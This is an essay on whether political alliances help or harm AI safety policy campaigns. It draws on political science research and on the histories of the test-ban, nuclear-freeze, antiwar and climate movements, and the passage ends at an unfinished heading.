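# Political coalitions around AI risk and whether they become liabilities

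## How a cause comes to belong to one political side

Political coalitions around AI risk are alliances between people who want the law to guard against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence and groups with their own reasons to join them. These partners may be trade unions, churches, parents' organisations or national-security conservatives. Members need only share a demand and can disagree about everything else, as did the groups that came together in 2025 and 2026 against federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state AI laws. Allies bring members, money and access to legislators, but also enemies, further demands and, in the United States especially, a party label. Campaigners against older dangers faced the same trade-off. On climate change, the best-known example, supporters and opponents now divide largely by party, a pattern political scientists call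 partisan sorting.

An ally is a liability when it loses a cause more support, votes or lasting policy than it brings. Public support is the easiest of the three to measure, because pollsters can ask how many people in each party favour a policy. Legislators' votes can differ from public opinion, because legislators also answer to party leaders, donors and primary voters. A policy is lasting if it is still in force after the other party takes office. An ally can help a cause in one of these ways and harm it in another. For example, a party that embraces a cause may deliver a law within a year, but its embrace may also make the next government want to repeal that law.

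### Leaders first, voters later

*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) starts from the observation that most issues never become tied to a party. Officials argue over many questions that the public ignores, and an issue only occasionally becomes so contentious and long-lasting that it changes what the parties stand for. Carmines and Stimson call this issue evolution and divide it into steps. First, party leaders move apart on the issue. Voters notice that the parties differ, and those who care about the issue then warm to one party and cool towards the other. Finally, party loyalty and opinion on the issue line up across the electorate, partly because some people convert and partly because new voters replace old ones.

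Carmines and Stimson's test case was racial desegregation. At the end of the Second World War, the Republicans in Congress had the more liberal record on it. The Senate began to shift in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced some racially liberal northern Republicans in the 1958 elections. But when pollsters asked in 1960 which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 55.9% saw no difference, 22.7% named the Democrats and 21.3% named the Republicans. The first notable movement among voters came in 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's programme. In the statistical model, changes in Senate voting predicted changes among voters four years later, and changes in House voting predicted them two years later. The effect depended on how people with strong views on race felt about the parties. Once Carmines and Stimson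 accounted for those feelings, neither the votes in Congress nor mere awareness of party differences had any measurable effect of its own. The gap between the two parties' supporters kept widening through the 1970s, when race was no longer a prominent issue.

Leaders may shape public opinion less than this account implies. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a writer who has published a book on such shifts accepts that divisions among leaders spread to the public. But the writer argues that a new issue has no "right position" yet, so politicians look for whatever will win them a primary or a general election. On that view, voters' existing leanings help decide which side leaders take.

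### Why politicians take a cause in

David Karol's *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) explains the leaders' moves by treating a party as a coalition of groups with intense preferences, which politicians have to manage. Sometimes a group already in the party changes its demands, and politicians change with it because they are often more attached to their allies than to their old positions. This is coalition maintenance, and Karol's chapter of that name uses trade policy as the example. Sometimes politicians adopt a new position to bring in a new group, as Karol's *Coalition Group Incorporation* (2009) describes for abortion and gun control. That process is slow, since entrenched incumbents tend to resist the newcomers and the party changes fully only as those incumbents leave. On issues where no organised group is pressing, such as defence spending, politicians may try a position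 in the hope of pleasing voters at large. Karol's *Coalition Expansion* points out that they can reverse these positions quickly, because no group holds them to it. A cause that wants lasting commitment from a party therefore has some reason to become one of its groups, even though it would then carry the party's label.

A cause doesn't always end up belonging to one party. Karol notes in *Red, Green, and Blue*, a later study of environmental politics, that suffragists won over politicians in both parties until votes for women were no longer controversial. Prohibition split both parties for as long as it lasted. Environmentalism became a Democratic cause largely because of who already belonged to each party. Business had leaned Republican since Lincoln's day, so a movement whose usual opponents were businesses was always likely to find Democrats easier to persuade.

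### Why one cause arrives with others attached

Layman, Carsey and colleagues (2010) argue in *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics* that the parties now add new disputes while keeping the old ones, a pattern they call conflict extension. Political scientists had long held that a new dispute between the parties replaces the old one. Carsey and Layman's *Our politics is polarized on more issues than ever before* presents survey data from 1972 to 2012 in which Democrats and Republicans in the electorate move apart on jobs, health insurance, aid to African Americans and abortion at the same time.

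Layman and colleagues trace the change to the way parties pick candidates. Reforms in the 1970s moved presidential nominations into primaries and caucuses, where issue activists have unusual influence. This gave candidates without the support of the party's existing activists a reason to recruit new ones with a new issue. George McGovern, who lacked the support of the Democrats' urban and labour wing in 1972, turned to the antiwar movement. Ronald Reagan and other Republicans courted evangelicals on abortion and school prayer. Once several such groups have joined a party, anyone who wants its nomination has to satisfy all of them. The party also can't easily keep a group out because, as Karol notes in *Explaining Party Position Change* (2009), American parties have no formal membership and neither admit nor expel anyone.

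The activists then shift their own views towards their party's, even though their opinions are unusually firm. In *How our partisan loyalties are driving polarization*, Carsey and Layman (2014) followed convention delegates who were active in both the 1992 and 2000 campaigns. The Democrats and Republicans among them had moved further apart on all six issues measured, from abortion to defence.

For a campaigning group, taking on an ally's cause usually looks like a sensible trade. It may attract members who care about both causes, please a donor who does, or give the group access to legislators it could not reach alone. Most importantly, a group that turned out for the unions' bill can ask the unions to turn out for its own. *A Theory of Political Parties*, by Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, describes how such trading leads groups to develop a common agenda and screen candidates for nomination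 by it. Bundling, which joins two or more demands in one programme or bill, puts the same trade in writing. Groups drop a borrowed cause when it starts to divide the members or alarm the donor, when it loses the group a vote it needs more, or when the ally stops returning the favour.

A group can refuse to trade support across issues by following a single-issue strategy, taking a position on one cause only and working with anyone who supports it. Conflict extension makes this strategy harder to sustain. Carsey and Layman observe that insurgent groups that might once have pressed a single issue now tend to take strident positions on many. Tea Party activists, for example, talked mainly about taxes and the size of government but were just as conservative on cultural questions.

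### How far voters follow

Party leaders influence voters through party cues, signals that people use to decide what they think. In a classic experiment, reported in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), liberal and conservative students read an invented newspaper report on a welfare plan. Some read about a plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with generous extras, and others about one that paid $250 and offered almost nothing else. Cohen also randomly varied which party the report said backed the plan. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated it 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if they did not. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. The plan's generosity had no comparable effect. The students ranked their party's view last when asked what had influenced them.

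An experiment in which 72 committed partisans read one fabricated article is weak evidence about an electorate, and later work has found smaller effects. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues*, tested 70 real news articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, with and without the articles' party cues, and found that the cues had mostly modest effects. This may be partly because real articles give readers more information about the policy. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakens party cues, while thinking harder does not weaken them by itself. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that a party's endorsement raises support among its own followers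 and lowers it among the other side's.

Opinion within each party can shift a lot over several years. Between January 2006 and June 2013, as the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat, the share of Democrats who found government surveillance programmes acceptable rose from 37% to 64%, while the share of Republicans fell from 75% to 52%. Carsey and Layman doubt that many people changed parties over surveillance during this period.

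A group that settles into one party also risks capture, meaning its party can ignore it because it has nowhere else to go. Frymer developed the idea in *Uneasy Alliances* (2010) from the history of African American voters. Both parties courted white swing voters by keeping their distance from Black voters, whose alternatives were unappealing. Frymer also applies the idea to gay and lesbian voters and to the Christian right. The Christian right's experience shows that capture need not be permanent, or at least that loyalty can bring results after a long wait. In 2022, justices appointed by Republican presidents ended the constitutional right to abortion.

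### A majority that cannot pass a law

Suppose that 70% of voters in each of two equally large parties favour a policy. Its supporters then form an alliance that ties it to Party A. Support rises to 85% in Party A and falls to 40% in Party B. Overall support drops from 70% to 62.5%, which is still a comfortable majority.

In the US Senate, though, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a determined minority. Suppose Party A has 53 seats and Party B has 47, and each senator votes as most of their party's voters want. Before the alliance, all 100 senators had reason to vote yes. Now only 53 do, and the missing seven votes must come from a party in which 60% of voters do not support the policy. If the president belongs to Party B and vetoes the bill, even 60 votes are too few, since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The alliance reduced public support only modestly, but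 it left the bill without enough votes to pass. Real legislation is not far from this example. Karol, drawing on work by James Curry and Frances Lee, notes that even now few major laws pass on one party's votes alone.

The example is deliberately severe. Senators do not always vote the way their voters want, so 70% support in both parties does not guarantee that a bill will pass. Even a popular bill dies in committee if no leader thinks the issue is worth the time, and an alliance that makes it a priority for Party A may be the only reason a bill reaches a vote. Most state legislatures pass ordinary bills by simple majority, so where Party A governs, fervent support from one party can help a bill more than mild support from both. In the Senate, the 60-vote threshold also protects a law after it passes, because repeal usually needs 60 votes too. An executive order is easier to undo, since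 a new president can revoke it on the first day.

### AI safety policy and the two parties

AI safety policy means laws and rules meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over AI systems and catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons. Its advocates typically want developers to test powerful models before release, report dangerous incidents, allow outside audits and pay for the damage they cause. A Republican can defend these rules as national security or as protection for families from large technology companies, but can just as easily attack them as red tape that helps China take the lead. A Democrat can defend them as consumer protection or attack them as a distraction from discrimination and lost jobs.

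That openness helps explain why early AI lawmaking in the United States was bipartisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators, only 2% of those they approached, and studied how AI bills passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Neither party was yet identified with the subject, and sponsors could steer it away from policy fields the parties already fought over. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy field it falls into. Academics tend to be acceptable to both sides, while civil rights groups or technology executives can provoke the opposing coalition just by getting involved.

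Public opinion on AI still looked mostly undivided by party in 2026. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, two in three thought the government had done too little about AI, with almost no gap between the parties, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Yet the Pew Research Center reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This reversal, with a Republican in the White House, resembles the parties' earlier swap over surveillance. Agreement between the parties' voters is also weak reassurance that an issue will stay nonpartisan. Polls in 1960 showed no party gap on race, although the parties' positions in the Senate had already shifted.

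### Did the alliance do it?

Groups choose their allies, which makes it hard to tell what effect an alliance with a party had. A campaign that is already losing may turn to a party in desperation, and its defeat will then look like a result of the alliance. Another may join the party whose voters already agreed with it, in which case the sorting began before the alliance. And since conflict extension has pulled the parties apart on so many subjects, an issue that polarised after an alliance might have polarised without one. Cohen avoided these problems by randomly assigning what each participant read, which can't be done with the history of a movement.

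One partial substitute is timing. Carmines and Stimson showed that Congress moved before the voters did, which counts against the idea that politicians were merely following opinion. But some other force could have moved both, and the evidence covers only one issue over 36 years, with some of the survey figures reconstructed. Another partial substitute is comparing politicians who represent the same voters. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, looked at states with one senator from each party. If the parties disagreed about the environment only because they represent different places, these pairs should have voted much alike, but they were about as far apart as the Senate as a whole. Geography therefore cannot be the main explanation, though the comparison does not separate the influence of allied groups from that of donors, activists or party leaders.

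Legislators' own explanations also help show whether an alliance hurt a cause, though a politician who wants to vote no may use an unpopular ally as an excuse. The case against an alliance is strongest when support fell soon after the alliance formed, fell most among people who disliked the new ally, and held up in places where campaigners made the same demand without that ally.

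## The campaigns against nuclear weapons, from the test ban to the freeze

During the Cold War, American campaigners against nuclear weapons had to decide whether allies with the wrong politics could ruin their cause. In 1960 a senator charged that communists had infiltrated the leading group against nuclear testing, and its leaders responded by excluding communists. Three years later the United States signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. A second movement, for a freeze on nuclear weapons, won ballot measures across the country in 1982 and entered the Democratic platform in 1984, months before the Democratic candidate lost 49 states. The order of events does not fit well with the claim that exclusion made the first movement succeed or that a party's endorsement made the second fail.

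### SANE and the Dodd inquiry

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement in which 48 prominent Americans called on every country to stop nuclear tests immediately. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who favoured world government, co-chaired it with Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Radioactive fallout was getting into food, so world federalists and pacifists could both argue for an end to testing to people who belonged to neither group. SANE soon had more than a hundred local groups.

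On 19 May 1960 SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally. The speakers included the union leader Walter Reuther, the socialist Norman Thomas, the Democratic governor of Michigan and Alf Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate. Six days earlier, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee had taken testimony from Henry Abrams of SANE's Greater New York committee. *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960), the record of that inquiry, covers allegations that communists had planned and organised the rally. Immediately after the rally Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat on the subcommittee, accused SANE of letting communists infiltrate the organisation.

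The sociologist Nathan Glazer (1961) gives the fullest contemporary account in *The Peace Movement in America, 1961*. SANE first told Dodd that it resented Congress's intrusion and could uphold its own principles. Its national committee then adopted a rule against anyone whose "party discipline or political allegiance" kept them from criticising totalitarian states as freely as other countries. The rule affected New York most, where the city committee, not the national office, had chartered more than fifty local groups. In November 1960 the national leaders ended those charters, and groups that wanted to stay had to apply for new ones that contained the rule.

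By Glazer's count, about half the New York groups refused or were about to, and some of them set up a rival Greater New York Conference of Peace Groups. Three people resigned from SANE's national boards and sponsoring committees, including the chemist Linus Pauling and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee. A. J. Muste, a leading pacifist, criticised the decision in print. He also opposed a united front with communists, but he thought a group that stated its position plainly would not attract them. He was bitter that some of SANE's leaders had met a member of Dodd's staff. Most of the students who turned out for the movement's demonstrations agreed with him. New York had three separate peace demonstrations at Easter 1961, and the National Guardian (1961), a left-wing weekly, attributed this partly to the split.

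Glazer, who belonged to another peace group, thought the exclusion was right. He believed that few party members had joined SANE and that those few mattered little. He worried about a larger number of people who judged the United States harshly and the Soviet Union kindly. They set a tone in some local groups that drove away anti-communists who might otherwise have worked for disarmament and made influential politicians suspicious of the movement. This is a clear case for treating an ally as a liability, but Glazer wrote only months after the new rule took effect, so he could report whom SANE had lost but could only predict that it would win better-connected supporters.

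The rule did not end the Senate's attacks on SANE. *Dodd fires again as peace groups plan Easter actions* (Light, 1961) reports that on 8 March 1961 Dodd again told the Senate of "serious Communist infiltration". That month the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, issued charges based on secret testimony from 24 witnesses. Nine of them were heads of New York SANE groups who had refused to answer questions about communist membership. SANE replied that it had dealt with the matter in November, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. H. Stuart Hughes, a Harvard historian and SANE sponsor, thought Eastland wanted to discredit the entire disarmament movement by linking it to communism. If Hughes was right, no purge would have satisfied Eastland. *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, a statement defending the subcommittee, cites the subcommittee's evidence about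 infiltration of the test-ban movement as a reason for its inquiry into Pauling's petition on nuclear testing. Pauling refused to name the people who had helped to organise the petition.

It is also uncertain whether Dodd caused the split. *From the Bottom Up* (2003), a history of SANE in New Jersey, dates the divisions to the group's founding. It finds that local activists were further to the left, and more often women, than earlier historians had recognised, and that the national leaders were more isolated and autocratic. Dodd's charge may have triggered a break that was coming anyway, though he made it just after SANE had shown it could fill an arena.

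### Women Strike for Peace and the test ban treaty

Women Strike for Peace, by contrast, refused to screen its members. It began in the autumn of 1961, after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests and the United States prepared to do the same. Some 50,000 women, mostly middle-class mothers of young children, demonstrated in more than sixty communities. The group's refusal to screen led to three days of hearings before the House Committee on Un-American Activities on 11–13 December 1962, recorded in the committee's *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1962). According to Bush's *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace* (2017), the women fared better with the public than the committee did.

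That outcome shows that a group could survive an investigation without excluding anyone. Whether SANE could have done the same is less certain. Women Strike for Peace presented its members as worried mothers in white gloves and flowered hats, which made them awkward targets. SANE had a formal structure of charters and boards, and prominent sponsors with reputations to protect. The committees may also have become less frightening in the intervening two years.

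In the same month as the hearings, Cousins met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the Soviet Union. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and when Cousins called on President Kennedy before leaving, Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the administration wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter with proposals for a treaty.

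Negotiations then stalled over how many inspections a year each country would allow. Khrushchev had persuaded the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, believing the Americans would settle for that, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After six hours, Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as an honest misunderstanding, but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins urged Kennedy to make a speech that would change the atmosphere and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter drew on. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. Negotiators settled the treaty on 25 July, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after a citizens' committee directed by Cousins campaigned for it.

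Few protest leaders have had this kind of access, and much of it had sources other than SANE's 1960 exclusion of communists. Cousins edited a national magazine, and he had helped persuade the Democratic presidential candidate to campaign on a test ban in 1956, before SANE existed. The Pope set up the first trip. Defenders of the exclusion can reasonably guess that Kennedy would never have trusted an emissary whose organisation tolerated communists, but senators were still alleging in 1961 that communists had infiltrated SANE, and Kennedy used its co-chair the following year. Historians differ over how much the missions mattered. Wittner calls Cousins's role critical, while Pietrobon (2016), who drew on secret White House recordings, considers it important and overlooked but only a small part of the whole.

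The contribution of Women Strike for Peace is harder to trace, because it would have worked through public opinion. Wittner credits the Senate vote to the citizens' committee, lobbying by the administration and widespread anti-nuclear feeling, and nobody has worked out how much of that feeling each group produced. In 1961 Glazer doubted that public opinion had done anything to interest Kennedy in disarmament, and credited scientific advisers instead. But he thought a hostile public could still block a treaty in the Senate, where ratification takes two-thirds of the votes. On that view, both groups helped most by making the treaty politically safe for senators to vote for, which did not depend on whom the groups admitted.

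The test ban lasted, but winning it deprived the movement of its best issue. The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, and fear of fallout, which had drawn most of SANE's supporters, subsided. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, treats the years from 1963 to 1980 as one long decline in concern.

### One demand for a freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ended that decline with a proposal designed for people outside the peace movement. In mid-1979 she suggested that peace groups unite behind two aims, a halt to the nuclear arms race and an end to military intervention abroad. By December, when she addressed a conference of anti-nuclear groups, she had dropped the second aim and changed the first. The groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons,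 and Forsberg told them to ask the Soviet Union to stop as well. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (quoted in Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). She told Time that the demand "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*).

Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, which would leave them roughly equal and open the way to reductions. She and a fellow activist planned a campaign through 1984 that would start with peace groups, then move to churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and finally elections. Activists in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot in November 1980, earlier than planned, and won in 59 of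 62 towns. The national campaign turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups and put its headquarters in St. Louis, to keep its distance from the usual centres of protest.

Ronald Reagan's presidency brought the freeze campaign many of its supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave the administration "ironic" credit for the revolt, because its officials had talked so wildly about nuclear war. In March 1982 the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy and the Republican senator Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution. On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York by Wittner's estimate, or 750,000 according to Macmillan's American history textbook. The march's slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", combined the freeze with a demand for social spending.

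The ballot measures that autumn dealt only with the freeze. Voters in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, about a third of the national electorate, could vote on it. They approved it in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. New Jersey's measure covered only a mutual freeze by the two superpowers, and it passed in every county, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. National polls also found majority support. Six polls in 1982 and five in 1983 gave nearly the same result, and in the 1983 polls an average of 72% of respondents favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it.

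By late 1983 the freeze had the endorsement of more than 370 city councils, one or both legislative chambers in 23 states, the Roman Catholic Church, the main non-fundamentalist Protestant denominations, and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of trade unions. The movement was weaker in the South, but it had some support in conservative places. *The Freeze Down South*, published in Southern Changes, describes West Virginia as sending an unusually large share of its young people into the armed forces. Only one of the state's four House members voted for the freeze in 1982, but organisers there worked district by district and got the state senate to endorse it by 28 votes to 5.

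### Reagan's charges and the vote in Congress

*The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* recounts that the White House set up an interdepartmental group in spring 1982 to win back control of the nuclear debate. Robert McFarlane, who chaired the group and later became national security adviser, told Wittner that its members came from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and elsewhere, and had instructions to go around the country speaking against the freeze.

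Reagan also made a version of Dodd's accusation. In October 1982 he told veterans that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of the freeze. On 11 November he said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. Asked for evidence, he cited two articles in *Reader's Digest* and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence of Soviet direction or manipulation. The FBI report released in March 1983 supported him.

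Reagan's charge, like later accusations about who funds AI safety groups, concerned hidden sponsors more than the merits of the proposal. It seems to have done the campaign little damage. Average support in the polls was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982, although a national average could hide a fall among Republicans. The breadth of the coalition and Forsberg's insistence that the Soviet Union stop too probably helped. It is hard to portray Catholic bishops, the conference of mayors and the school administrators' association as agents of Moscow. SANE had less of both protections, but it also faced its accusers only a few years after Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign.

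Some Republicans still rejected the freeze label. Barry Goldwater, the conservative senator from Arizona, opposed new missile production in 1982 because he thought the country had enough weapons, but he insisted "I'm not one of those freeze-the-nukes nuts". That December, Congress refused Reagan money to manufacture the MX missile immediately. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with stimulating the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme, though they noted that Congress had only delayed the money.

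The freeze resolution failed in the House by two votes at the first attempt, according to Macmillan's textbook, and passed on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that it was non-binding, and that Reagan's supporters had amended it just before the final vote so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Members could therefore vote for the freeze without stopping any weapons. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar resolution.

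In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost every state except Minnesota. There is no good evidence that the freeze contributed to his defeat, and it probably moved few votes either way. Reagan won about 59% of the vote. If voters in 1984 liked the freeze as much as poll respondents had in 1983, then at least 31 in every 100 both favoured it and voted for Reagan. More than half of his supporters would then have agreed with the movement but not cared enough about the freeze, or not blamed Reagan enough, to vote against him.

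### Did the Democrats absorb the freeze, or did the freeze move Reagan?

Those who think the Democrats absorbed the movement can point out that its energy went into a symbolic resolution and a losing campaign, that no president negotiated a freeze, and that the movement had faded from public view by the late 1980s. What remained of it merged with SANE in 1987. A history of the freeze from Macmillan partly blames the campaigners' moderation, which it says limited their force, but it also argues that they pushed policymakers towards a less confrontational Cold War.

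The dates complicate this account. Press coverage fell rapidly after 1983, before the Democrats adopted their platform. Forsberg's plan had always called for the movement to enter electoral politics by 1984, so the party did not lure it away from another strategy. "Capture" also poorly describes a movement that kept a Republican sponsor in the Senate and whose allied party was out of power.

Wittner argues that the freeze was much more successful than it looked, and the best evidence is what Reagan said. Reagan had opposed every arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated, but in April 1982, the month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he began to declare in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the Soviet leader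 and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. From 1985 he had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met leaders of the Western peace movement and said that his thinking had absorbed their demands. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals.

The evidence that the movement influenced Reagan is good for his language and weaker for the treaties. His rhetoric changed within weeks of the resolution, while he was planning for an election. McFarlane remembered the freeze as a possible "serious partisan political threat" in 1984, so Reagan was apparently under pressure partly because Democrats might use it. That threat was gone after November 1984, since Reagan could not run again and the movement was shrinking, but he went on to negotiate anyway. Gorbachev's arrival, and perhaps Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, explain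 this period better than American protest does, unless the movement also influenced Gorbachev. Wittner thinks it did, but Gorbachev needed to cut military spending, so he had other reasons to welcome disarmament and an obvious reason to praise Western peace groups.

### Antiwar protest after a party victory

The freeze faded after its party lost. Activists often fear the reverse, that supporters will stop protesting once their party wins, and the movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan is a better test of that fear. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas's *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011) draws on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at 27 protests, most of them in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, between January 2007 and December 2009. Heaney and Rojas asked demonstrators about their party, membership of organisations, reasons for coming and views of the wars. They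 also interviewed 40 movement leaders and watched lobby days, vigils and planning meetings.

Many Democrats stopped attending antiwar protests after Barack Obama took office in January 2009, even though he kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. Their share of protesters fell from 37% that month to 19% in November, while the share belonging to third parties rose from 16% to 34%, according to a University of Michigan account, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Democrats had been more likely to attend if they held strongly anti-Republican views, and that motive weakened once Republicans lost power. The broadest antiwar coalition collapsed, and smaller, more radical groups took over. The movement's radical flank, or more extreme wing, became a larger part of it mainly because moderates had left.

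Crowds shrank over the same period. Econlib (2011) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the largest protest, in January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people, while protests by October 2009 drew hundreds. The newspaper also reported that the Democratic share fell from about half to roughly a fifth over the three years.

These figures show that Democrats left faster than others, but their departure alone cannot explain the collapse. In a crowd of 100 that was half Democrats, about 37 Democrats would have to leave for their share to fall to 20% if everyone else stayed, and the crowd would shrink by a little over a third. The actual crowds shrank by about 99%, so nearly all the non-Democrats must have stopped coming as well. Heaney and Rojas argue that without Democrats the movement lost the critical mass and broad coalition it needed to organise large events. That is plausible, but exhaustion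 after years of marching would produce the same pattern among non-Democrats.

Their later book, *Party in the Street*, accepts part of this. In a passage quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, they write that partisanship does not entirely explain the decline, and that burnout, lack of money, internal conflict and lack of success also contributed. But they argue that if party loyalty had played no part, Democrats and non-Democrats would have behaved alike. The book also finds that Democrats were more likely than others to think Obama was managing the wars well, and to turn to other issues. MoveOn, a large liberal campaigning group with many Democratic members, officially remained antiwar but put its effort into health care reform.

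In the ZNetwork review, the antiwar organiser David Swanson disputes who was responsible and when. He remembers the big drop coming in 2007, when Democrats had taken Congress and were turning to the presidential race, and blames organisations that had grown too close to the party. In March 2007, he writes, MoveOn asked its members to choose between the Democratic leadership's war-funding bill and nothing, leaving out a rival plan to fund withdrawal because it knew members would prefer that plan. Heaney and Rojas reply with evidence that the main organisations worked harder in 2007 and 2008 while ordinary activists lost interest, and that leaders' decisions mattered more from 2009. Surveys at protests are poorly suited to settling this because they reach only the people who came.

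Another possible explanation is that American forces in Iraq were shrinking. But Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* quotes a passage in which Heaney and Rojas found more continuity than change between George W. Bush's war policies and Obama's, and the escalation in Afghanistan gave protesters a new grievance. David Meyer, a political scientist who has written a history of the freeze, draws a more cautious lesson in an endorsement of Heaney and Rojas's *Party in the Street*. He says the movement stalled after it helped elect a president who seemed to share its goals, and he sees this as part of a standing dilemma over whether to work inside or outside mainstream politics.

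The finding may also be specific to its period. Heaney and Rojas note that Americans divided by party far more over Iraq than over Vietnam, and argue that this made the movement against the Iraq war rise and fall with the parties in a way the Vietnam movement had not. The freeze campaign, which won majorities in nine states and had a Republican co-sponsor, came before much of this partisan division.

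## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans thought the government was spending too little on the environment. That was about as much support as the nuclear freeze had in 1983. The freeze faded before the parties could fully divide over it, but climate change stayed on the agenda, and the parties came to disagree about it more than almost any other issue. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action on climate change, according to Pew polling reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap has never been smaller than 51 points in the decade Pew has asked the question.

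One explanation is that environmentalists built alliances only with Democrats. Another is that Republicans were too close to business to accept policies that threatened oil and coal companies, whatever alliances environmentalists built.

### The gap in the polls and in Congress

The 1990 figure comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, which the sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap analysed for the years 1974 to 2012. Democrats always wanted more environmental spending than Republicans did, and The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes the gap as steady until 1990. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has written the most detailed case against the movement's choice of allies, reads the same data differently in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. He puts the gap at about ten points in the 1970s and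 says it closed during the 1980s because support rose faster among Republicans. In both accounts, the gap widened after 1990. Democratic support stayed roughly level while Republican support fell steeply.

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought human pollution was the main cause of rising temperatures. In March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, so the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Only 6% of Republicans now worry a great deal about global warming, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. Among all adults, 44% do, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Over these years concern became concentrated in one party, but the public as a whole did not turn against the cause.

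The parties in Congress began to separate before their voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that also endorses candidates, rates members of Congress from 0 to 100, mainly on their votes. Karol finds that most members had mixed records in 1969 and 1970, with Democrats only modestly greener on average. Many southern and western Democrats voted against the League's positions, and a fair number of northeastern Republicans voted for them. From the late 1970s the ratings split increasingly along party lines, and by 2015 most members scored near 0 or 100. The parties in Congress were moving apart even while Republican voters were becoming more supportive of environmental spending. Carmines and Stimson found that the parties in Congress also divided before voters did on race.

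### Ozone, Al Gore and the oil companies

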